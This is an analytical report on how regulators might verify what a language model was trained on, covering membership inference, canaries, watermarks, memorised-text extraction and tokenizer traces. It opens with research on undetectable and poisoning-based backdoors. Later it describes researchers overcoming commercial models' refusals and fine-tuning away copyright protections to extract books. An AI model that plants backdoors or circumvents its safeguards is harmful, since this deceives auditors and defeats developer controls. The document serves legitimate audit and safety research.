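A developer can also hide something in a model through the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The bank finds nothing wrong when it tests the model on ordinary applications.

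Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results, which differ in what the bank can see.

If the bank can only query the model, the company can put an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. It adds a component that checks part of each input for a valid digital signature and determines the output when it finds one. Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature, so no efficient method of querying will find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes, like most of modern cryptography, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who could read the weights might still notice the signature checker, because the construction does not hide it.

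The white-box result, for a bank that has the weights and the training data, covers much simpler networks, in which the developer fills the first layer with random numbers and trains only the output layer. A dishonest developer draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Telling them apart from ordinary random numbers would require solving certain lattice problems, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. A second version, for another simple network, relies on a different hard problem. The developer otherwise follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data, so an auditor who checked the data and the code but not the source of the randomness would miss the backdoor.

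The white-box theorem does not show that anyone can do this to a current language model. Developers of language models go on to adjust all the layers by gradient descent, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the hidden pattern would survive that. The theorem also does not show how common backdoors are. The security company Semgrep wrote in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open-source models, though it also thought that nobody could reliably detect such poisoning.

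*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for backdoors that outsiders plant by poisoning the training data. It considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples, where the labels mark which inputs should trigger the backdoor. If training can teach the model the secret rule for these triggers from those examples, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn the rule by repeating the procedure. Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights agreed with the proof. But the defender must first obtain the examples, and the proof covers learning the rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The result also gives little assurance to a regulator who distrusts the developer, because a developer can tamper with the randomness or the weights directly.

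### Positive and negative claims

Finished weights still contain a lot of evidence about training. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes recovering passages of books from models whose developers had not disclosed their training data. The researchers used comparison texts as negative controls to help rule out lucky guesses. They claimed only that the models had learned from the recovered passages, not from the whole books. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, that is strong evidence the passage was in its training data.

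Failing to recover a passage is much weaker evidence, because models do not memorise everything they learn from. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer used a certain novel, and its search recovers a passage from 5% of the novels a developer has used. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls only to 0.475 ÷ 0.975, or about 49%. Repeating the search may not help, since it cannot recover passages that the model never memorised. A search that detected 90% of used novels would lower the probability to about 9%, but only for that one novel.

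*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes the same problem in arms control. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but has no comparable way to prove that it lacks one. Inspectors therefore ask states to declare their sites and activities, check those declarations, and look for omissions and inconsistencies. They can also account for most of a scarce input, which shows that little is left for undeclared activities.

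Most of the five sample claims are negative, even where their wording sounds positive:

| Claim | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| No opted-out works were used | Negative | One work available only from sources that had opted out would refute it |
| Trained from scratch | Negative: no other model's weights or outputs | A statistical link to an earlier model would refute it |
| Training stayed below a compute threshold | Negative: no further computing | Records of a large enough undeclared run would refute it |
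| Independently tested before release | Positive | A genuine, dated report from the tester would establish it |
| Written reasoning never penalised | Negative | One record of a penalty would refute it |

For the second claim, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers tests of whether a model was trained independently of an earlier one, but the tester needs at least part of the earlier model's training data and the order in which it was used. Passing such a test would clear the developer only of copying the earlier model.

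The compute claim suits the accounting method best. Suppose a developer's chips could have performed at most 3 × 10^25 operations during the relevant months, and inspectors can trace 2.5 × 10^25 of them to other work. That leaves at most 5 × 10^24 for the model, which is below the European threshold of 10^25. The inspectors would also have to be sure that the developer had not rented more chips elsewhere.

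The testing claim is the only positive one, but running a test does not change a model's weights, so they hold no trace of it.

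## Can a regulator tell whether given documents were in the training data?

Suppose a French newspaper tells a regulator that a foreign developer trained a model on its archive, and the developer will not confirm or deny it. The regulator can use membership inference, which checks whether the model predicts the newspaper's articles better than expected for text it was not trained on. Researchers call documents in the training data "members" and all others "non-members".

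Such a test can show that a developer trained a model on a collection of documents if the regulator has good comparison material, but a regulator examining a closed foreign model usually won't have it. The test can rarely show that the developer used one particular document.

Researchers first studied membership inference as a threat to privacy, which is why many papers call the tests "attacks". In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tried it on classifiers built with online services from companies such as Google and Amazon. One dataset consisted of hospital discharge records, where a patient's presence in the data can itself reveal something private.

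### From probabilities to a verdict

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The tester runs a document through the model, notes the probability of each token that actually came next, and takes its natural logarithm. The result is a negative number that is closer to zero when the prediction was better. If a document has T tokens with log-probabilities ℓ₁ to ℓ_T, the simplest score is their average:

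mean log-likelihood = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T) ÷ T

A second score, Min-K%, averages only the tokens that the model predicted worst:

Min-K% = average of the lowest K% of the log-probabilities

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) explain in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* that if a model has memorised a text, it should assign a fairly high probability to even the least predictable parts.

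The third score needs a reference model, meaning a similar model that did not learn from the document:

reference ratio = mean log-likelihood under the tested model − mean log-likelihood under the reference model

Take the sentence "Yesterday the heron stole my sandwich", with each word as one token, and score the five words after the first:

| Word | Probability, tested model | Log | Probability, reference model | Log |
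|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| heron | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| stole | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| my | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| sandwich | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.25 | −1.39 |

The mean log-likelihood is −1.84. With K set to 40, Min-K% is the average of the two lowest values, those for "heron" and "stole", which is −3.11. The reference model's mean is −1.98, so the reference ratio is 0.14, which means the tested model assigned the text a higher probability than the reference model did.

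The first two scores mostly measure how predictable a text is. A parking notice will score higher than a poem even if the poem was in the training data and the notice was not. The reference ratio largely removes this problem because the notice is easy for both models to predict.

To set a threshold for flagging documents, testers usually score some documents known not to be in the training data and choose a threshold that only 1% of them exceed. They then flag any suspect document that scores above it. This gives a 1% false-positive rate for the suspect documents only if the documents used to set the threshold resemble them in everything except membership in the training data.

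Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. A test with an AUC well above 0.5 may still identify very few members at a low false-positive rate.

### Tests that mostly detected dates

Most developers do not publish their training data, so researchers had to guess which documents were in it ("members"). One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia pages about events, treating pages from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Several membership tests did well on it.

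Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that a test can do well on this benchmark without using a model. They wrote a program that found the latest date mentioned in each passage and guessed "member" if that date fell before 2023. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 52.3% of members, compared with 43.2% for the best published test that used a model. A classifier that looked only at which words appeared in the passage caught 94.7%. On all eight benchmarks they examined, methods with no access to any model beat the best reported results.

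Narrowing the date gap did not fully solve the problem. One benchmark compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March, and that month's papers were about 25 times more likely than February's to contain either "GPT-4" or a label used in submissions to one conference. A short list of telltale words again did slightly better than the best test that used a model, although both caught fewer than 3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

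The same weakness affects tests designed for closed models. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) gave a model the first half of a document, asked it dozens of times to continue, and measured how many word sequences in the continuations matched the real second half. The test needs only the model's text outputs. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the AUC was 0.83 on a benchmark split by date and 0.55 on a harder one that compared old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge the problem with dates and say they kept the older benchmarks because few others work for closed models.

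Some high scores come from giving models extra training on the member documents before the test, which leaves a much stronger trace than one article among trillions of tokens. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pop Quiz Attack*. They turned each document into four multiple-choice questions and classed it as a member if the model answered at least two correctly. The average AUC was 0.873. Even if a model guessed at random among four options, it would get two or more right 26% of the time, and the document would be classed as a member.

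*G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for someone who has the weights, such as a regulator working with the developer. The test adjusts the weights slightly so that the model assigns a document a lower probability, then measures how the model's internal activity changes. The paper's experiments used models trained further on the documents the test was meant to detect, and some of the documents it was meant to rule out were questions paired with wrong answers. A model may assign a wrong answer a low probability whatever documents it was trained on, so the test may partly have been detecting wrong answers.

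Detection tests score lower when the comparison is fairer. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched documents from the training data with documents outside it on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. They confirmed that a classifier using only the words did no better than chance. They then ran 18 tests on OLMo 2, an earlier family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The best average AUC was 0.68. Problems from purpose-built mathematics datasets were far easier to detect than anything else, and without them most of the difference between training stages disappeared. Scores rose as models grew from one billion to 13 billion weights but hardly improved at 32 billion, so the larger size of leading models may not make detection much easier.

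Shi and colleagues also found that a mismatch between members and non-members raised or lowered the AUC of individual tests by as much as 0.42. On one set of mathematical web pages, it raised the score of one simple likelihood test by 0.29 and lowered that of another by 0.31. A badly chosen comparison can therefore wrongly clear a developer as easily as it can wrongly incriminate one.

### Can anyone bound the false-positive rate?

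Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that better benchmarks will not make membership inference tests suitable as proof. A court wants to know how likely the test would have been to flag a newspaper's article if the developer had left it out. Measuring this would require training the model many times without the article and counting how often the test flagged it. Outsiders cannot do this because they do not know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and training a large model even once costs too much.

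Testers therefore use substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find fault with each.

The most common substitute is a set of other documents that the developer cannot have used, such as articles published after training ended. Besides the problem with dates, this set shows only how often the test flags other documents with this one model. The regulator needs to know how often the test would flag this article across all the models the developer might have trained without it. Suppose half of those models would happen to predict the article very well, and none would predict the comparison articles well. The test would show no false positives on the comparison articles, yet have a 50% chance of wrongly flagging this article.

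A tester can reduce the problem with dates by comparing articles published just before and just after data collection ended. But this works only for articles from those few weeks, and developers' stated cutoff dates are not always accurate. The developer may also have last collected the newspaper's site a year before the cutoff. Then none of the tested articles would be in the training data, even though many older ones would be.

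Even if an author shows that a model assigns a higher probability to the published version of a text than to an unpublished draft, this doesn't prove that the model was trained on the text, because publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name by lot and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. If a developer removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data, the model would still find "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone" more probable than "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone", because it would have learned from encyclopedia pages, reviews and fan sites.

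Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag data that was not in the training set but closely resembles data that was. An accused developer could undermine the auditor's evidence by showing a judge the test's high error rate on such data.

The argument is convincing for an arbitrary document and a closed model, though the tests can still supply leads. Zhang and colleagues themselves regard random marks planted before publication, and long passages that a model reproduces, as sounder evidence. The argument also depends partly on nobody being able to retrain the model without the document, and somebody can come close to doing that with a small open model.

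### An experiment with a twin

The Allen Institute trained the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has one billion weights, on four trillion tokens and then on 50 billion tokens of selected material, in a shorter stage called mid-training. It published the data, the starting checkpoint for mid-training and the random seed that determined the order of the data. For *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues reran all of mid-training from that checkpoint, with the same data in the same order, except where they substituted documents of their own.

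The experiment used 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The documents in each pair came from the same kind of source and had similar length and similar predictability under the starting checkpoint. A coin flip decided which one went into the training data. The inserted documents made up 0.135% of the tokens in that training stage.

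The institute's own model, trained from the same seed on the original data, served as the twin. It is close to the model that Zhang and colleagues say testers need, which is the same model trained without the documents. The coin flips also deal with the problem of dates, because chance alone decided which documents were members.

The main results concern 4,832 pairs of documents, with one document from each pair inserted into the training data once. To make sure that neither document was already there, Banaei and colleagues searched all the training data, more than eight trillion bytes, and discarded any candidate that shared a passage of 40 words or more with it.

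Inserting a document raised its mean log-likelihood, relative to its partner's, by 0.0221. In other words, each token became about 2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so the effect is certainly real. But it varied a great deal from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 0.0309, and this made individual documents hard to identify:

| What the tester compares the model with | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
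|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (best of seven scores) | 0.566 | 1.6% | Not given |
| The published starting checkpoint | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| A model trained on the original data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| The twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

Every score that used no reference model was within 0.07 of chance. Min-K% reached 0.527 and the mean log-likelihood reached 0.519. The reference ratio missed more than 96% of the documents that were in the training data, even with the twin, which no real investigator would have.

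Adjusting each score for how much it varied from token to token raised the detection rate from 3.8% to 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of source instead raised it to 16.5%, and doing both raised it to 31.4%. With these separate thresholds, 52% of the StackExchange posts were detectable, compared with 5.5% of the full-length scientific papers. Banaei and colleagues describe these results as exploratory because they had specified only the plain reference ratio in advance.

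The largest study so far of a more elaborate test gives little reason to expect better results. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied a method that trains many reference models, some with a given text and some without, and compares the tested model with each group. They trained more than 4,000 models of up to one billion weights and typically used 128 for each attack. When the tested model had been trained on a typical amount of data in a single pass, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Half of the candidate texts were in the training data, but of the 1,000 texts rated most likely to be in it, 287 were not. Many verdicts could also change if the model were trained on the same texts in a different order.

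The OLMo 2 experiment produced a higher AUC with a simpler test, probably because the twin model shared almost all of the tested model's training and the documents were added late in training. Both studies found a real average effect, but it varied too much between documents to establish that any single document was in the training data.

### Why a collection is easier

A group of documents is easier to detect because the variation between them averages out. Let d be the average effect divided by its standard deviation across pairs. The number of matched pairs needed is roughly:

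n = ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ d)²

The first number corresponds to a 5% false-positive rate and the second to an 80% chance of detecting real use. With the twin, d is 0.71, so n is 12.3, which rounds up to 13 pairs. With the published checkpoint, d falls to about 0.27 and the test requires 87 pairs.

A regulator would probably not fine a company on evidence that wrongly implicates one innocent developer in twenty. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% changes the 1.645 in the formula to 3.09, which raises the number of pairs needed to 31. A newspaper with thousands of articles could easily supply that many.

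The harder requirement is that the comparison documents match the ones being tested. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had kept out of the training data also became more predictable, because the new model had learned from many other papers. Their mean log-likelihood was 0.0421 higher under the new model than under its twin model. That is nearly twice the 0.0232 that a paper gained over its partner by being in the training data.

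Without matched comparisons, this shift would produce false accusations. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers that were not in the training data with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more papers would not help, since the shift affects all of them. Similarly, a model trained on several other French newspapers would predict this newspaper's articles unusually well, so the regulator would need comparison articles from the same newspaper.

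### How common members are

Prevalence matters here just as it did for the sniffer dog. Suppose a regulator screens 100,000 documents with the twin as the reference model, catching 3.8% of members and wrongly flagging 1% of non-members:

| Members among the 100,000 | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (0.2%) | 8 | 998 | 0.8% |
| 5,000 (5%) | 190 | 950 | 17% |
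| 50,000 (50%) | 1,900 | 500 | 79% |

If 0.2% of the documents tested were in the training data, fewer than one in 100 flagged documents would actually have been in it. The inserted documents took up about 0.2% of the positions in the training stage. Even with the 52% detection rate for StackExchange posts, about nine in ten flags would be wrong at that prevalence.

Which row applies depends on what the regulator already knows. A search through a national library for anything the developer might have used would fall near the top of the table. If server logs show that the developer's crawler downloaded half of a newspaper's articles, the bottom row may be closer. But the test would miss 48,100 of the 50,000 members, so the lack of a flag is almost no evidence in the developer's favour.

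Banaei and colleagues also tried to identify individual members while keeping the expected share of false accusations to 5%. Even when half the candidates were members, they could not identify any with the plain reference ratio. With the version adjusted for variation between tokens, they identified 54 of the 4,832 members and wrongly named three non-members.

### Copies, forgetting and post-training

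Developers often train on several copies of the same text, because popular articles appear on many sites. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test detected 6% of scientific papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. The rates for repeated papers are rough, because each comes from about 100 pairs and the threshold therefore depended on one or two scores. The results still suggest that a widely reprinted article is much easier to detect than an obscure one, although the regulator might be detecting the reprints rather than the original.

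The model also forgot much of what it had learned. Banaei and colleagues scored every document at checkpoints saved every 1,000 updates. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the stage's 23,852 updates, the effect peaked at 0.0843 and then fell to 21% of that, or about 0.018. For documents inserted after update 20,000, the effect peaked at only 0.0217, because the learning rate shrinks during the stage, but 82% of it remained, which is also about 0.018. Someone who looked only at the finished model would see similar traces from early and late documents and might conclude that it had forgotten nothing. The similarity depends on this model's schedule of learning rates, so it may not occur in other models.

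The evidence survived post-training in weaker form. Banaei and colleagues put both the new model and its twin through the institute's full post-training recipe, and 89% of the average effect remained. But the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, and for StackExchange posts it fell from 0.962 to 0.745. This is moderately good news for regulators, who usually examine a model after post-training.

These results come from one small model and one late stage of training. Each inserted document also started at the beginning of the model's reading window, which may have made it easier to detect than a document in an ordinary training run. Nobody has repeated the experiment on a model of the size that most concerns regulators.

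### What an importing regulator could reproduce

| What the experiment had | Could a regulator get it for a closed foreign model? |
|---|---|
| Many documents from one source | Yes, if the owner of an archive helps |
| The probability of every token | Only if the provider reveals it |
| Matching documents known to be outside the training data | Rarely with certainty |
| A reference model made from the same recipe | Only with the developer's data and code, and enough computing power |

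The newspaper can supply its archive, so the regulator can at least test whether a collection was in the training data. But if the service returns only text, the regulator can't calculate the reference ratio, which requires the model's probabilities. It would have to use a method like that of Hallinan and colleagues, which was barely better than guessing for GPT-4o on the harder benchmark. If the model were open-weight, the regulator could run it and read the probabilities directly.

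Comparison articles are harder to find. Articles published after the model's release cannot be in the training data, but they differ in date from the articles being tested. Unpublished articles are a fair comparison only if the newspaper held them back more or less at random, and editors usually have reasons for rejecting an article. Older published articles match better, but the regulator must confirm that they are absent from the training data. Banaei and colleagues did this by searching the Allen Institute's data, but a regulator cannot search a closed developer's data.

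A close reference model is the hardest of the four to get. The regulator could use another company's model, but it would differ from the tested model in many ways besides whether it had learned from the newspaper, and it may have been trained on the same articles. The OLMo 2 experiment used a published checkpoint from the tested model's own training run, and even that raised the number of pairs needed from 13 to 87. Developers of closed models don't normally publish such checkpoints.

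If the law let the regulator demand the developer's data and recipe, the regulator could search the data for the newspaper's articles, which is far more reliable than inferring their presence from probabilities. A membership test could still help check whether the developer had handed over everything. The regulator could train a reference model on the disclosed data and see whether the developer's model predicted the newspaper's articles better than the reference model did. Banaei and colleagues needed only 16 chips for their new mid-training run, but their model was small and they repeated only a late stage of training. For a leading model, the regulator would need either a lot of computing power or the developer's help, and a developer hiding data would have an incentive to interfere with the result.

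## Can marked or memorised text prove what a model was trained on?

A newspaper can prepare evidence before it publishes by adding a randomly chosen mark to its text. Zhang and colleagues reject ordinary membership inference as proof, but accept it for text marked this way. Suppose the French newspaper writes a list of 1,000 meaningless codes, picks one at random and hides it in its web pages, where crawlers will read it but people won't. The hidden code is called a canary. When a foreign developer releases a model, the newspaper measures the probability the model assigns to each of the 1,000 codes and ranks the codes by that probability.

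If the developer never used the newspaper's pages, nothing about the model depends on which code the newspaper drew. Whatever the model's ranking, exactly k codes fill the top k places, and the published code was equally likely to be any of the 1,000. So:

chance that the published code ranks in the top k by luck = k ÷ 1,000

If the published code ranks first, the p-value is 0.001, meaning that luck alone would produce such a result once in 1,000 times. If it ranks fourth, the p-value is 0.004. Nobody has to retrain the model without the newspaper's articles, because the codes not drawn in the lottery serve as the comparison. Zhang and colleagues point out that the result holds even if the model behaves oddly on certain codes, since the newspaper was no more likely to draw those codes than any others.

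The newspaper must be able to show that it fixed the list and held the draw before publication, for example by depositing the list and the result of the draw with a notary. The code must also be something nobody would quote, unlike the name of a fictional hero. If the newspaper tests 50 models and reports only the best result, the chance of getting at least one first place by luck rises to almost 5%.

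A regulator could test a developer's claim that it used no opted-out works by planting canary codes in its own opted-out pages. It would have to do this before the developer collected its data, and it would need the model's token probabilities to rank the codes. Getting the model to memorise the code would be harder.

### How many copies does a mark need?

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps to catch copiers. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried the same trick on a model with 1.3 billion weights, which its developers trained from scratch on three trillion tokens. The researchers used another language model to write "trap" passages and inserted each one into a different public-domain book, between one and 1,000 times. The training run went through the books twice. This table gives the AUC for telling the traps from similar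 passages left out of the training data, using a comparison with a reference model:

| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Most of these scores are close to chance. The best result required 100,000 tokens of traps in one book, which few novelists would accept, since the average book in the collection was only 98,000 tokens long. A news site, however, could spread hidden copies of a trap over thousands of pages, and Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a standard web crawler picked up a trap hidden in a page's code.

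Even the best trap is weak evidence alone. With an AUC of 0.748, it would rank about 250th on average among 1,000 candidates. But a publisher could plant 20 different traps, each drawn at random and repeated 1,000 times. If the model had not trained on them, their average rank would be 300th or better only about once in 1,000 times. If it had, and each trap was as detectable as the best one, their average rank would usually be that good. Less predictable traps are also easier to detect. Among the longest, most repeated traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to 0.8 for the least.

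Developers often remove duplicates from their data, which threatens any mark that depends on repetition. Deleting duplicate documents does not remove the traps, because the pages around them differ, but some developers also delete any run of 50 or more tokens that appears more than once. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, avoided this by changing a few tokens in each copy. With ten copies of a 100-token trap, changing four tokens per copy lowered the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87, and spacing the changes evenly broke up the long identical runs. A single copy gave an AUC of 0.59. These figures come from briefly training an existing model on 100 books, so they do not show that ten copies would be enough in a training set of trillions of tokens.

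Meeus and colleagues found that common filters for badly formed or improbable text did not remove their traps. A developer trying to evade the traps could keep only the text that a human visitor would see.

### Watermarked text

A watermark spreads the mark through the wording. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and a language model writes or rewrites the text with a slight preference for green ones. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. In an example that Zhang and colleagues cite, a watermarked passage had 28 green tokens, compared with about nine expected if a person had written it. The probability of that happening by chance is about 7 × 10^-14.

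Some watermarks are "radioactive", meaning that a model trained on the marked text develops a faint preference for green tokens in its own writing. Zhang and colleagues describe research that detected this preference with high confidence when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. That may be a realistic share of a small post-training dataset. In Olmo 3's main pre-training run, however, 5% would be 275 billion tokens, and a newspaper with a million articles of 1,000 tokens each has only one billion.

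A newspaper could instead combine watermarks with the canary test. It would prepare several rewordings of each article, each watermarked with a different key, then publish one at random and keep the others private. If a model consistently assigns higher probability to the published versions than to the private ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Each article needs to appear only once, so removing duplicates from the training data would not delete it, but the newspaper would need many articles because each leaves only a faint trace. It would also have to let a machine reword its articles. Other sites might quote the published wording, so a positive result would show that the wording reached the model, but possibly through one of those sites.

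### Drawing out memorised text

For works already in circulation without marks, the strongest evidence is that the model can reproduce their text, which is called extraction. Researchers usually give the model 50 tokens from a book and check whether it continues with the exact next 50. If they can see the probability the model assigns to each correct token, they can multiply these to get the chance of an exact continuation without running the model thousands of times. Even if every correct token had a 90% probability, the chance of getting all 50 right would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

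Zhang and colleagues give a rough bound on false alarms:

false-positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried ÷ number of plausible continuations

If a writer had two reasonable choices at each of 50 tokens, there would be about 10^15 possible passages. Someone who tried a million prompts would have about a one in a billion chance of producing the right passage by luck. This calculation treats all continuations as equally likely, which is badly wrong for proverbs, legal boilerplate and short phrases.

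Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore measure how often a model reproduces text that it cannot have learned. They score the suspect passage and N similar passages from outside the training data:

p-value = (1 + number of outside passages that score at least as high) ÷ (N + 1)

This is nearly the canary formula, except that the tester chooses the comparison passages afterwards, so the result depends on how well they match the tested passages. On Wikipedia articles, a 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 model reproduced ten-token endings from outside its training data about 24% as often as endings from inside it, so about a quarter of the apparent successes were false positives. Cooper and colleagues also repeated an earlier method of searching for prompts that produce a given quotation. It found prompts for a famous line from the hockey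 player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model's training ended.

The problem largely disappears at 50 tokens, or about 37 words. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tested 14 models on 200 books, starting a new 100-token passage every ten characters. It counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of completing it exactly. In a novel published after training ended, the most probable passage, excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations, fell below that threshold by a factor of about 10^13.

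The results varied greatly between books. The researchers could extract passages covering 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, counting a passage as extractable if the model had at least a 50% chance of completing it exactly. At a 1% threshold the figure was 91%, and they reproduced nearly the whole book from its first few words. For *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, the figure was below 0.4% at both thresholds. Across a large sample of books in the training data, only about 0.6% of passages were extractable, so a developer could truthfully quote that average while its model held almost all of George Orwell's *1984*.

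A match identifies a text but does not always show where the developer got it. Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, completed a few passages from a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The passages were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

### Whole books from commercial services

A regulator can sometimes extract text from a closed model using only its replies. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation and then kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages with at least 100 matching words, in the same order as the book. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

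| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with the first request, but the researchers had to overcome refusals from Claude and GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking of the developers.

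Ahmed and colleagues chose mostly books that Llama was known to have memorised, but most of their attempts still recovered 10% or less. They recovered nothing from any of the four models for one older romance novel, or for the control, a novel published in July 2025, after all four had finished training. They used only one control book, but a match of thousands of consecutive words is so unlikely to be chance that it hardly needs a statistical test.

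### What filters hide

GPT-4.1 stopped reproducing *Harry Potter* at the end of the first chapter. It may have memorised more, since developers train models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and add filters that block it. Google's service sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to its policy on reciting copyrighted material.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested whether a model still holds text that these protections stop it from reproducing. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B both before and after the post-training that made it a chatbot. The earlier version reproduced a great deal of the test books, but the chatbot reproduced very little. After Liu and colleagues trained the chatbot further on novels by Haruki Murakami, it reproduced most of the missing text, including text by other authors. That text was not in the novels, so the chatbot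 must have kept it all along. A regulator with the weights could do the same, and some developers of closed models sell further training as a service.

The paper's best-known figure is much less reliable. It reports that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of some books after similar training. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the figure counts matches of only five words, pooled from 100 attempts at every excerpt. The prompts were detailed plot summaries, so a model could sometimes rebuild a short phrase from words in the prompt. The researchers also did not run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training. When they trained GPT-4o further on machine-written stories instead of novels, it still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which they presented as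 a sign of very little extraction.

Cooper's criticism of the percentage is convincing. According to Liu and colleagues' own breakdown, 77% of the words counted as reproduced in the experiments that trained on one author and tested on others came from matches of five to nine words. But Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine, and some exceeded 460 words. These passages are enough to show that a chatbot's refusal to reproduce a book is poor evidence that the book was missing from its training data.

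Failing to extract a text from a model is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, even without filters. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a test of AMALIA, a Portuguese language model, on documents from a collection used to train it. The testers gave the model the first half of each document. In more than 99% of cases its continuation matched no more than six consecutive words of the second half.

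### Traces in the tokenizer

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. Developers usually build the tokenizer's vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly joining the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The vocabulary therefore records which strings were common in the tokenizer's training data. Many developers publish their tokenizers, partly so that customers who pay by the token can check their bills.

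OpenAI's vocabulary includes the token "davidjl", which comes from a Reddit user's data. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) used such unusual tokens to test whether a tokenizer was trained on a given dataset. They trained many tokenizers with and without the dataset, found the tokens that tended to appear only when it was included, and looked for them in the tokenizer under investigation. The AUC was 0.771 for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, and larger datasets were easier to detect. Training a tokenizer takes little compute, so a tester can repeat it without the suspect data, which is not feasible for a large model, but the tester still has to guess what the rest of the data looked like.

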